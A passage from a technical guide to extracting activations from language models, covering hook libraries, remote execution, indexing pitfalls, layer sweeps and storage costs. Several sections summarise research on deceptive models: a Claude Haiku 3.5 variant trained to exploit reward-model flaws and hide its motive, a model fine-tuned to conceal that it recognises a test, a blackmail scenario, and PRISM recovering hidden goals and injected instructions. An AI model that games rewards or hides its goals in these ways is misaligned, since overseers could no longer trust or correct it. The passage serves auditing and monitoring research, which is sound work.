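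Each model's code declares which class of module the library's hooks attach to. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that if someone swaps in a different class, such as a custom attention kernel, the hooks stay attached to the old class and never run. The standard loading function updates the declarations for replacements that the user has registered, but someone who builds the model by hand has to update them separately.

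### Named hook points in TransformerLens

TransformerLens adds modules to the model so that hooks can read values that aren't at existing module boundaries. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that each hook point is an identity module, which returns its input unchanged. It exists only to give a hook somewhere to attach. The library's original model class, HookedTransformer, reimplements the transformer with a hook point at each value of interest, including the stream between the two blocks of a layer. The names are the same for every architecture, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the stream after the sixth layer in both GPT-2 and Llama.

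The library's `run_with_cache` function attaches hooks, runs the model, removes the hooks, and returns the logits along with an activation cache indexed by name. By default the cache contains everything, which is convenient on small models. Judging by the shapes of the listed activations, a full cache for GPT-2 is about 19 times as large as a cache of only the vectors after each layer for short texts, and about 50 times as large at 1,024 tokens, because the attention scores and weights grow with the square of the text's length. A name filter lowers peak memory use during the run because the library then stores only the matching activations. Moving the cache to the CPU afterward doesn't lower that peak.

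Version 3 of the library recommends a different class, TransformerBridge, which wraps the Hugging Face model instead of reimplementing it. It supports more than 9,000 models, according to TransformerLens, and its activations match Hugging Face's by default. The older class, which the library still includes but has deprecated, alters the weights when it loads them, so many of its activations have different values. With the new class, the extraction looks like this:

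```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")
with torch.no_grad():
    logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
        inputs["input_ids"], names_filter="blocks.5.hook_out")
x = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"][0, 2]
```

The name has changed from `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` to `blocks.5.hook_out`. Much published code uses the old names, and a filter written for them may match nothing in the new class. The cache then lacks the expected entry, and looking it up raises an error. A compatibility mode makes the old names work again, but by default it also changes the activation values as the old class did, so a probe trained on the bridge's raw activations may no longer work.

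`run_with_hooks` and `run_with_cache` both remove their hooks after one run. Hooks added with `add_hook` stay until the user calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`, which leaves hooks marked as permanent in place unless the user asks to remove those too. Hooks on the same point run in the order they were added, so a copying hook added after an editing hook records the edited value.

### Tracing with NNsight, and running remotely on NDIF

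NNsight lets a researcher write the extraction as if the activation were already available:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

nn_model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
with nn_model.trace("The dog eats the apples."):
    x = nn_model.transformer.h[5].output[0, 2].detach().clone().save()
```

NNsight defers the code inside the `with` block and runs it together with the forward pass. Execution pauses at each line that requests a module's output until the model reaches that module. Only values marked with `.save()` remain available after the block. `.save()` neither copies a value nor detaches it from the gradient record, so local runs need the same precautions as raw hooks.

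The NNsight library exposes the inputs, outputs and gradients of every module. According to its documentation, it can also access values computed inside a module that are not the input or output of any module. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, wrote one experiment twice, first with raw hooks and then with NNsight. The experiment set three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, which made the model answer "lie" where it would have answered "truth". The intervention took six lines of code with hooks and three with NNsight.

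Separating the description of an experiment from the machine that runs it matters more than the saving in lines, because the experiment can then run on a different machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs. Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the experiment to NDIF, which runs it and returns the saved values. For very large models such as Llama 3.1 405B, NDIF splits the parameters across many GPUs, sends the experiment to each of them and gathers the results, so the researcher's code doesn't have to handle the splitting.

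Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because research on model internals lagged behind the models. Of the papers in their survey published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They blame this partly on engineering barriers, since even loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about 1 TB of GPU memory. In their benchmarks, setup time on a researcher's own cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while a request to NDIF skipped the loading. NDIF was about as fast for ordinary inference as Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a model. It was much faster for experiments that change activations, because Petals has to send the hidden states to the user and back.

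A researcher who runs a model remotely can use only the models that the service hosts, needs an access key, and sends the prompts to someone else's machine. It also matters more where the researcher selects the activation, because calling `output[0, 2].save()` inside the block downloads one vector, while saving the whole output and selecting afterwards downloads every position.

In NNsight, an activation isn't available after the tracing block ends unless the code calls `.save()` on it. Code that reads two layers should access the earlier one first, because the model computes them in that order. NNsight uses each model's own module names, so code for GPT-2 doesn't run on Llama without changes. The library nnterp, which is built on NNsight, renames the parts of every model to one standard layout, according to its *Documentation*.

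### Indexing errors

A wrong index usually raises no error and returns a vector of the right length from the wrong place, which makes it more harmful than a mistake that does raise an error. According to TransformerLens, keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs in code that uses its cache.

Layer numbering differs between extraction methods. Hugging Face puts the embedding output at index 0 of `hidden_states`, so `hidden_states[6]` is the stream after layer 6. In a list of modules, index 0 is the first layer, so the same vector is the output of `h[5]`. The table shows how to request the stream at two points in a model with 12 layers. It includes vLLM, an inference engine, because its option for saving hidden states uses another convention for the last layer.

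| Route | After layer 6 | After layer 12, before the final normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, `hidden_states` | `[6]` | usually not included |
| Raw hook or NNsight on GPT-2 | output of `h[5]` | output of `h[11]` |
| HookedTransformer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.11.hook_out` |
| vLLM | layer id 6 | layer id 12 |

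An error of one layer is easy to miss because each layer only adds to the stream, so neighbouring snapshots are often similar. A probe trained on layer 5 by mistake may do nearly as well as one trained on layer 6. The error causes problems when someone mixes two indexing schemes, for example by computing a direction from `hidden_states[6]` and then adding it to the output of `h[6]`, which is one layer later.

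In GPT-2, `hidden_states[0]` includes both the token embedding and the position embedding, as does `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` in HookedTransformer. A hook on the token embedding module, or HookedTransformer's `hook_embed`, gives only the token embedding.

#### The last entry

In Hugging Face's versions of GPT-2, Llama and most other language models, `hidden_states[-1]` is the vector after the final normalisation, ready for the unembedding matrix, rather than the stream as it leaves the last layer. Users have been unsure about this for years. In *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone using version 3.1 of the library asked whether the last of GPT-2's 13 arrays came before or after the final LayerNorm. The current documentation has no rule for all models, only a warning that the last entry doesn't always match `last_hidden_state`, the final vector that the model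 returns separately, because some models normalise or otherwise process that vector before returning it.

The unnormalised stream after GPT-2's layer 12 is therefore missing from the tuple, and a researcher who wants it needs a hook on the last layer. Subtracting `hidden_states[11]` from `hidden_states[12]` doesn't give what layer 12 wrote, because only the second vector has been normalised. A plot of vector length by layer will also show a sudden change at the end that comes from the normalisation, not the last layer's computation. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM's last-layer output is not normalised, so a probe trained on Hugging Face's last entry will receive differently scaled inputs if it is run on vectors from vLLM.

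#### Tensors, tuples and dimensions

In older versions of the Transformers library, a GPT-2 layer returned a tuple whose first element was the residual stream, so a lot of existing code reads `output[0]`. In current versions the layer returns the array itself, though the attention module still returns a tuple. On an array, `output[0]` selects the first text in the batch. For one text, `output[0][:, -1]` used to give the vector at the last position, with shape [1, 768], but it now gives the last coordinate at each of the six positions. Python raises no error because both results are valid arrays. The `isinstance` test in the code above handles both tuples and arrays.

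Some modules return neither a tensor nor a simple tuple. The Kempner Institute's tool stores nothing for these modules and raises no error, so its documentation recommends checking that every requested layer has produced a value.

The built-in option can go wrong in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its training software, some custom models put a single array of shape [batch, position, width] in `hidden_states` to save memory. With such a model, `hidden_states[-1]` selects the last text in the batch instead of the last layer. Hugging Face's `generate` function returns one tuple per generated token, each with one array per layer, so `hidden_states[0][6]` is the stream after layer 6 for the whole prompt.

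#### Shifted positions

Two tools can give the same token different indices. By default, TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text token to the front of any text it tokenises. In an example from its documentation, the six-token prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" produces seven positions. In the sentence about the dog, index 2 would then be " dog" instead of " eats". The TransformerBridge code above avoids this shift by passing token IDs instead of text.

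Padding causes the same problem in a batch. To process texts of different lengths together, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, index −1 is a padding token in every text except the longest. If the padding is on the left, index −1 is the last real token, but every index counted from the start is off by the amount of padding.

### Checks that catch mistakes

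Decoding the token ID at the chosen position catches most position errors. Here, `tokenizer.decode(inputs["input_ids"][0, 2])` should give " eats". Printing the array's shape catches most mix-ups between tensors and tuples, provided the test batch has at least two texts and the number of texts differs from the number of positions.

Causal masking provides another way to check positions. Replacing the later token " apples" with another single token must leave the vector at " eats" unchanged, apart from rounding, while replacing the earlier token " dog" should change it. If replacing " apples" changes the vector, the index probably points to a later token than intended.

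For the last layer, the researcher can recompute the logits. Let `x_last` be the output of `h[11]` at all positions, and `out` the result of the same run:

```python
logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(x_last))
torch.testing.assert_close(logits, out.logits)
```

If the logits match, `x_last` is the unnormalised stream after the last layer. If they match only when the researcher leaves out `ln_f`, the vector was already normalised. Using the model's own normalisation module is safer than retyping the formula, which differs between models. The comparison should cover all the logits, because a wrong vector can easily still give the right top token. For example, normalising a vector twice applies the learned multipliers twice, which distorts the logits but may not change the top token. A few models also change the logits after the unembedding (Gemma 2 limits their size), and the test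 has to include that step.

Earlier layers need a different test, which is to write a snapshot back into the model and see whether the output stays the same. Writing a vector back to the place it came from would prove little, because it succeeds at the wrong layer too. The test is more informative if the snapshot comes from one route and goes back in by another:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
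stream6 = out.hidden_states[6]

def write_back(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (stream6,) + output[1:]
    return stream6

handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(write_back)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        again = model(**inputs)
finally:
    handle.remove()
torch.testing.assert_close(again.logits, out.logits)
```

If the logits agree, `hidden_states[6]` and the output of `h[5]` are interchangeable. Putting the hook on `h[6]` instead would discard everything that layer 7 writes, so the logits should change. The logits would also agree if the hook never ran, so a second test is needed, in which writing back zeros in place of `stream6` must change the logits. If `stream6` comes from a run on a different text, the same function performs activation patching.

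Another check distinguishes the residual stream from attention and MLP outputs, which have the same shape. The stream after layer 6 minus the stream after layer 5 should equal the sum of layer 6's attention and MLP outputs, up to rounding. The two sides won't match if someone has hooked the MLP module by mistake and stored its output as the stream. This check works for GPT-2 and other models that add these outputs directly to the stream. Gemma 2 normalises each output before adding it, so the sum has to use the normalised outputs.

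## Choosing the layer and the token position

Code that passes all these checks can still copy a vector that doesn't contain the information the researcher wants. A model with 32 layers that has processed 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual stream vectors, one for each layer at each token position. Most studies use one layer and either one position or a simple combination of several.

### What a vector at one position can hold

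Causal masking makes the vector at a position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it. Each layer computes $x_i^l$ only from $x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}$, so even at deeper layers the vector does not depend on later tokens.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) extracts activations at the box letter in prompts that list 20 objects in sentences of the form "the apple is in Box F". Because the object comes before the letter, the vector at "F" can hold information about the object, but the vector at "apple" can't hold information about the letter. At the letter, a probe can be used to test for both the object and its place in the list.

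Depth also limits what reaches later positions, because something the model first computes in its second-to-last layer has only one attention block left to carry it there. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to report the value of one of its own neurons at an earlier token, then replaced that value during the run. For layer-2 neurons, the correlation between the replaced value and the report reached 0.86. For late-layer neurons at any token but the last, it was no better than chance. A different training method improved the reports, mostly for middle layers and positions. So the vector at the end of a text leaves out some of what the model computed along the way.

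A vector can, however, encode a prediction of upcoming text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They read the vector at the line break with a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The description mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model then wrote. The forum post *NLA Thought Anchors* reports that the model's final answer appears in such descriptions more often at positions closer to that answer.

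### A chat prompt, token by token

A chat model receives each message inside a template, a fixed wrapping of markers and role names. Here is the sentence about the dog as a user's message in the template of the Qwen3 models, assuming that the tokenizer splits it as GPT-2's does:

| Index | From the end | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | marker that opens a turn |
| 1 | −13 | "user" |
| 2 | −12 | line break |
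| 3 | −11 | "The" |
| 4 | −10 | " dog" |
| 5 | −9 | " eats" |
| 6 | −8 | " the" |
| 7 | −7 | " apples" |
| 8 | −6 | "." |
| 9 | −5 | marker that closes the turn |
| 10 | −4 | line break |
| 11 | −3 | marker that opens a turn |
| 12 | −2 | "assistant" |
| 13 | −1 | line break |

Suppose a researcher wants the vector at " apples". Index 7 is right for this prompt, but with three padding tokens on the left it selects " dog", and a system prompt at the front moves " apples" later by the length of the system prompt. Index −7 still works after both changes but selects " the" if the user leaves out the full stop. If the code applies the template without the opening of a reply, the last three tokens are missing, and −1 is the line break at index 10. It is safer to search for a recognizable token, such as the last marker that closes a turn, and count back from there.

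Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured the effect of extracting at the wrong token. They put a question and one possible choice in the user's turn, and trained probes on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to tell short-term choices from long-term ones. At first they extracted at position −1, the line break after "assistant", which is the same token in every prompt. The best probe was about 93% accurate. Moving to the last token before the turn's closing marker raised this to 99.2%, and the length of the steering vector they built from the activations rose from 2.62 to 30.30. Attention had evidently carried much of the information to the line break, since a probe there was about 93% accurate, so the earlier vector was not "essentially normalized noise", as the paper calls it.

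The later choice of token also isn't better for every purpose, despite its higher score. In this set-up the user's text states the choice, so a probe at the text's last token can succeed by recognising what the text says, whatever the model itself would prefer. The template tokens were more informative about the model's own preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let the model choose and plotted its layer-31 vectors, the short-term and long-term cases overlapped heavily at the marker closing the user's turn but were cleanly separated at "assistant", three tokens later.

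### How the usual positions compare

The last token of a name is a natural place to read facts about the person or thing it refers to, since no earlier vector can depend on the whole name. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) uses this position in answers that name an actor, and the last token of the number in answers to mathematics problems. Its code strips the closing marker and any final full stop from each answer before running it through the model, so that the last real token belongs to the name or number. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes the problem this avoids, which is that fixed indices often landed on padding or on the end-of-sequence token. The researchers switched to the closing parenthesis of the selected multiple-choice option, adjusting the index for each model.

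To study a judgment the model is about to give, researchers usually extract activations at the last prompt token. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, asked six models whether passages were relevant to a search query. They used the last prompt token because the activations there can contain information from the query, the passage and the instructions. In a chat prompt, this token is normally part of the chat template.

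A vector extracted close to the answer may encode the answer's form more strongly than its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. One vector came from the position just before a multiple-choice answer, and another from the end of the scenario, before the question and options. The researchers then changed how the answers mapped onto the option slots. The pre-answer vector shifted the probability margin by 0.218 towards the slot used during extraction, but by only 0.017 towards the option with the intended meaning. Extracting at the end of the scenario cut the effect on the slot by 98.3%, but the resulting vector still didn't control the meaning, even after the researchers rescaled it to the length of the pre-answer vector.

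If a property could appear anywhere in a long text, researchers combine positions. Write $a_s$ for the vector at position $s$, $S$ for the number of positions and $\theta$ for the direction a linear probe has learned. Averaging the vectors and then scoring the result is the same as averaging the scores:

$$\theta \cdot \left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} a_s\right) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} \theta \cdot a_s$$

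When a probe uses the maximum across positions, the result depends on whether scoring comes before or after taking the maximum. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the maximum of each coordinate across positions and scores the resulting vector, while *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scores every position and keeps the highest score. If the vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe direction is (1, −1), the first method gives 0, the score of (3, 3), and the second gives 3. The first method's result also depends on the residual stream's coordinate axes, which are largely arbitrary, so scoring before taking the maximum is easier to justify.

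An average dilutes a brief signal. If one token in 200 scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. The maximum keeps the 10, but it also keeps flukes, and longer texts have more of them. A compromise is to slide a short window along the text, average the scores within it at each position, and take the highest average. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared the mean, the maximum, the last token and a sliding window on five models. Cross-validation selected the maximum or the sliding window for all five, perhaps because a security flaw often occupies only a line or two of code. For truthfulness, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose the average. However, it first picked the five best layers using averages, and compared averages with the last token and with all tokens only at those layers, so it could have missed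 a layer where the last token works better.

Randomly sampling token positions can miss a brief signal. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens from each response. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method found such recognition less often than reading the model's text did. The model's explicit remarks about being tested took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Position was only part of the problem, because the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens next to a remark.

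### PRISM's selection rule

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, state exactly which vectors they use. PRISM is a system that reads a model's activations and lists the instructions in its prompt, including hidden goals and injected commands. For a reply of $T$ tokens, its input is

$$H_\ell = \big(h_\ell^{(t)}\big)_{t \in \mathcal{T}}, \qquad \mathcal{T} \subseteq \{1, \dots, T\},$$

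where $h_\ell^{(t)}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ for generated token $t$. For Qwen3.5-9B, $\ell$ is 16 and $\mathcal{T}$ is the last 128 tokens of the reply. That makes 128 vectors of 4,096 numbers per reply. The rule excludes all prompt positions, but it doesn't exclude information from the prompt, since attention heads can copy it into the reply's positions.

Gressel and colleagues varied how many tokens PRISM received and where in the reply they came from. PRISM recovered 52.8% of the instructions from the last 16 tokens, 61.6% from the last 32, 68.7% from the last 64 and 76.7% from the last 128. They didn't retrain PRISM for each length, so part of the loss may come from giving it shorter inputs than it was trained on. Position mattered less. PRISM recovered 79.4% from the first 128 tokens of the reply and between 66.4% and 71.0% from later windows, although only the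 longer replies are long enough to include those windows.

### Sweeping the layers

Researchers usually choose a layer by running a sweep. They extract activations at every layer, or at a spread of layers, train a separate probe or other reader on each, and compare the results on held-out examples. Gressel and colleagues trained a short version of PRISM for each of nine layers of Qwen3.5-9B and tested them all on the same 1,000 prompts. These versions had one round of training and no reinforcement learning, so their scores are lower than the full system's.

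| Layer | Validation loss | Recovered, ordinary requests | Recovered, hidden objectives | Recovered, all four types of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.231 | 32.9% | 1.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 1.137 | 64.9% | 5.1% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 0.805 | 95.0% | 32.2% | 54.6% |
| 13 | 0.784 | 95.9% | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| 16 | 0.759 | 96.1% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| 19 | 0.777 | 93.8% | 35.8% | 58.5% |
| 23 | 0.806 | 90.1% | 29.3% | 53.5% |
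| 27 | 0.816 | 89.5% | 27.4% | 50.4% |
| 31 | 0.845 | 85.9% | 25.4% | 48.7% |

Any layer from 10 to 19 would work for ordinary requests, but for hidden objectives the reader recovers about a third less when the layer is three above the best one. A researcher who tuned the layer on easy prompts would have had little reason to prefer layer 16 over layer 10. Each layer had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

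No single depth works in every case. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* uses layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues found their best probe at layer 26 of 36. In the six models Bernardelle and colleagues studied, relevance was hard to read in the early layers and easiest in the second half. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that layer profiles differed so much across models that it recommends choosing the layer separately for each. Fine-tuning may matter less than the model family, since in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every family tested.

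Sweeps often show a broad plateau of layers that perform about equally well, so which layer scores best is mostly chance. For example, layer 30 scored best in the published sweep in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions*, but the probes use layer 31 because it scored best in an earlier sweep. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) analyses 617 combinations of model, task, readout and probe. Besides the best layer, it reports the earliest layer that performs nearly as well and the gap in performance between the best layer and the last. These figures are more useful than the position of the best layer alone.

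The best layer for reading may not be the best one for intervening. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took the direction from their layer-26 probe and added it at each of nine layers. At a strength of 20, a score for favouring long-term answers rose from 0.17 to about 0.7 when they added the direction at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26. They suggest that interventions redirect later computation best in the middle layers. However, activation vectors are usually longer in later layers, so an addition of the same size is a smaller relative change there, which could explain part of the gap.

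### Why the best score is too high

The best score in a sweep tends to overstate a probe's accuracy, because each score is partly luck. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at all 32 layers of a model, and the test set has 100 examples. The measured accuracy at each layer then has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average about 79%. Trying ten positions at every layer would raise it to about 83%. With 10,000 test examples, the best of 32 would average only about 71%. In practice, the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and their probes tend to fail on the same examples.

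To avoid inflating the score, researchers choose the layer and position on one set of labelled examples and report the score on another. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals* chose the layer, the way of combining positions and the probe's regularisation by cross-validation, then scored the result on 152 separate samples. *Your Agentic LLMs* instead reports, for each model, the layer that scored highest on the held-out set. Its probes weren't trained on those examples, but the layer was chosen using them, so the headline scores are probably somewhat too high. The paper notes that a practical deployment could compare layers on other data.

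Bernardelle and colleagues chose the layer both with and without the test data, so their results indicate how large the bias is. They trained probes on 11,386 query–passage pairs with human relevance labels and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across six models and three versions of the task, choosing the layer on the test data raised the score by 0.013 on average. It made no difference in six of the 18 cases, and the largest increase was from 0.322 to 0.359, for Llama-3.1-8B on the four-level relevance scale. None of the increases changed whether the probe beat the model's own generated relevance label. A bias this small is plausible with thousands of examples, but it is weak evidence about the bias in a layer sweep tested on a hundred.

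Information can still leak between separate sets if they share material. Bernardelle and colleagues put all passages for a query in the same set so that a probe couldn't score well by learning about particular queries. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the short-term and long-term versions of each question together for the same reason.

The number of candidates can become very large. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to print a marker in its reply when it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the marker from activations at 11 points in the prompt, reasoning and reply, all before the marker appeared. Ten probes and 22 readouts from another method, the Jacobian lens, give 352 scores across those points, and some would look good by chance. They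 chose each probe's layer using labels from the original model instead of the marker, and took the layers for the Jacobian lens from earlier work. No method predicted the marker reliably, though reporting only the best of the 352 scores might have suggested that one did.

### A hidden theme that appeared at only one layer

In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the layer determined whether a reader revealed the main finding. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, then trained it to act on 47 of them (by adding chocolate to recipes, for example) and to hide why.

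The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint. At the template token that introduces the assistant's reply, its descriptions mentioned reward-model flaws, sometimes naming the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often included particular biases, so that layer still held information about the model's behavior, but they did not mention reward models, the theme connecting those biases. Earlier work with a different method had also found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint but not in later layers.

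The researchers picked the middle layer after the earlier work had located the theme there, an advantage that an ordinary audit would lack. For their general evaluations of three Claude models, they used the two-thirds point. An auditor who used that default here would have found the symptoms but probably missed the cause. The comparison covers one model with one implanted motive, and the researchers counted mentions by matching strings, so it doesn't establish that midpoint layers are better for audits in general.

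A second experiment supports this. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a vector, rebuilt a vector from the edited description, and replaced the original with it. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The two tests used different models as well as different layers, so the layer is only one possible explanation.

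Reading several layers reduces the dependence on a single guess about which layer to use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder that was trained only on layer 24 and tested on models with a secret word. For six of the words, it revealed the secret more reliably when given a vector from an early layer. The researchers then built a version that takes 28 vectors, one from each of layers 8 to 35. This version was more sensitive to early-layer information, but its vectors still all come from one token position.

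### Text the model wrote and text it reread

Researchers call activations "on-policy" if the model generated the text itself, and "off-policy" if the text came from another source. Apart from rounding, the same tokens in the same context give the same vectors whether the model is generating the text or processing existing text, so researchers can save a finished reply and extract its activations later in one parallel pass.

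That works only if the context is the same. Converting the reply to text and tokenising it again can split words differently, and some chat templates drop the model's reasoning from earlier replies. Gressel and colleagues tested how much context matters by keeping each reply fixed and extracting its vectors again while blocking attention from the reply to the prompt. PRISM's overall recovery fell from 76.7% to 53.8%, and its recovery of hidden objectives fell from 64.6% to 32.8%. When they replaced the user's message with a neutral placeholder, overall recovery fell to 44.3%. The vectors had lost much of what the prompt contributed, even though the words of the reply were unchanged. PRISM had never trained on such vectors, which may account for some of the drop.

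Recording during generation can also cause an off-by-one error. The model picks token $t$ from the vector at the position of token $t-1$, so "the vector when the model emits token $t$" could mean that vector or the one computed after token $t$ becomes input. Generation stops before the model processes the final token, so that token's own vector is missing, but running the model on the finished reply computes it.

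Text that the model did not write differs in more important ways. A model that rereads a human's false statement may represent it as false without intending to deceive, so a probe trained on such statements may not detect the model's own lies. The next token is also often one the model would not have picked. Much of the training data for readers is still off-policy because such text is plentiful. About 95% of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The resulting autoencoders gave useful descriptions of replies that Opus 4.6 wrote, but the researchers made no on-policy version for comparison.

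Comparing vectors from text the model wrote with vectors from text it was given is harder to defend. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) describes a method for correcting reasoning errors that takes the vector at one step of a correct solution the model was given to read and subtracts the vector at the same step of the model's own wrong solution. The difference is meant to point from wrong to right, but it also includes the difference between written and given text. The two solutions may also have quite different tokens at that step, perhaps a digit in one and an equals sign in the other. A cleaner comparison would sample many solutions from the model, sort them by whether the answer is correct, and extract the vectors at a matching token, such as the last one before the answer.

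## Extraction from large models and at high volume

The choice of layers and positions also determines how much data an extraction produces. For $T$ tokens, width $d$, $L$ layers and $b$ bytes per number, the size in bytes is

$$T \times d \times L \times b.$$

Large models usually compute in 16-bit formats, so $b$ is 2 in these examples:

| What the researcher keeps | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
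| One vector of width 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| 1,500 tokens, 80 layers, width 8,192 | 983 million | 1.97 GB |
| A billion tokens, one layer, width 4,096 | 4.1 trillion | 8.2 TB |

The 1.97 GB case comes from *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) and covers one long reply from Llama-3.1-70B. Storing the attention and MLP outputs as well triples the size to 5.9 GB. A billion tokens take up about 4 GB as token IDs, while their vectors at a single layer of Qwen3-8B take up about 2,000 times as much. Storing the vectors from all 36 layers would take 295 TB.

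The simplest way to reduce storage is to save fewer vectors. If the billion tokens come from a million texts, saving one vector per text, either from a single position or averaged across positions, reduces 8.2 TB to 8.2 GB.

A researcher who needs every position can write the vectors to disk in shards, which are files small enough to load one at a time. A 10 GB shard holds about 1.2 million vectors of width 4,096, so the billion-token set needs about 820 shards. If the run crashes, it can resume from the last complete shard. Each shard has to store the text, token and layer that each vector came from.

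The third option is to use each vector as soon as the model produces it, then discard it. A trained probe, for example, reduces an 8 KB vector to a single score. Training a new reader this way saves disk space, but each further pass over the data requires running the model again. Storage is therefore more useful when several experiments need the same vectors. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models of three sizes to imitate the hidden states of one 8-billion-parameter model. A single stored set of those states can be used to train all three.

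It also helps to store vectors before a step that makes them larger. Desai and colleagues study the logit lens, which multiplies vectors from intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens get the highest logits. In Llama-3.1-70B, each vector produces about 16 times as many logits as it has numbers. Their system stores the vectors during generation, computes the logits afterwards and keeps only the top few tokens.

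Extracting activations this way for 500 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B took 20 seconds, compared with 833 seconds for a baseline on the same four GPUs. The 41-fold speedup is large because the baseline reran the model for each layer, although one forward pass computes the vectors at every layer. The comparison doesn't measure how much extraction slows ordinary generation.

### Why a simple hook fails in a fast inference engine

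At these volumes, the model's speed matters as much as storage. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces an extraction plugin of the same name, estimates that Hugging Face's library is about ten times slower than vLLM. But the hook from the GPT-2 example relies on four conditions that may not hold under vLLM's usual settings: Python calls each layer in turn, a layer outputs the residual stream, the array has a separate row for each text, and the model processes every prompt token.

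#### Recorded graphs

A forward pass consists of many small GPU operations, and the CPU normally launches each one. During generation, the GPU often finishes an operation before the CPU has launched the next. Engines therefore record the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replay it. According to *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), a replay repeats the recorded operations with the same array shapes and memory addresses, without involving the CPU.

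Python doesn't run during a replay, so hooks don't either. A hook may run while the engine makes the recording, but the engine records on dummy input, so anything the hook stores then doesn't come from the user's text. A hook that waits for a transfer to the CPU, as `.cpu()` does, can also make the recording fail.

vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes the default settings. When every request in the batch is generating, one graph covers the full forward pass. When the batch includes prompts, vLLM leaves attention out and records the stretches between attention operations.

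Hooks work again in eager mode, which turns the recordings off, but the engine then runs more slowly. *ProbeX*, a project that runs probes inside live servers, measured 194% more time per output token in vLLM with one request at a time, and 76% more in SGLang, another engine. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b processed prompts 1.93 times as fast with the full pass recorded as in eager mode. The slowdown is smaller when each operation involves more computation, because the launches then take up less of the total time.

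#### Fused operations

Engines also merge neighbouring operations to avoid writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and reading them back. This is why fast attention code such as FlashAttention never outputs its attention weights.

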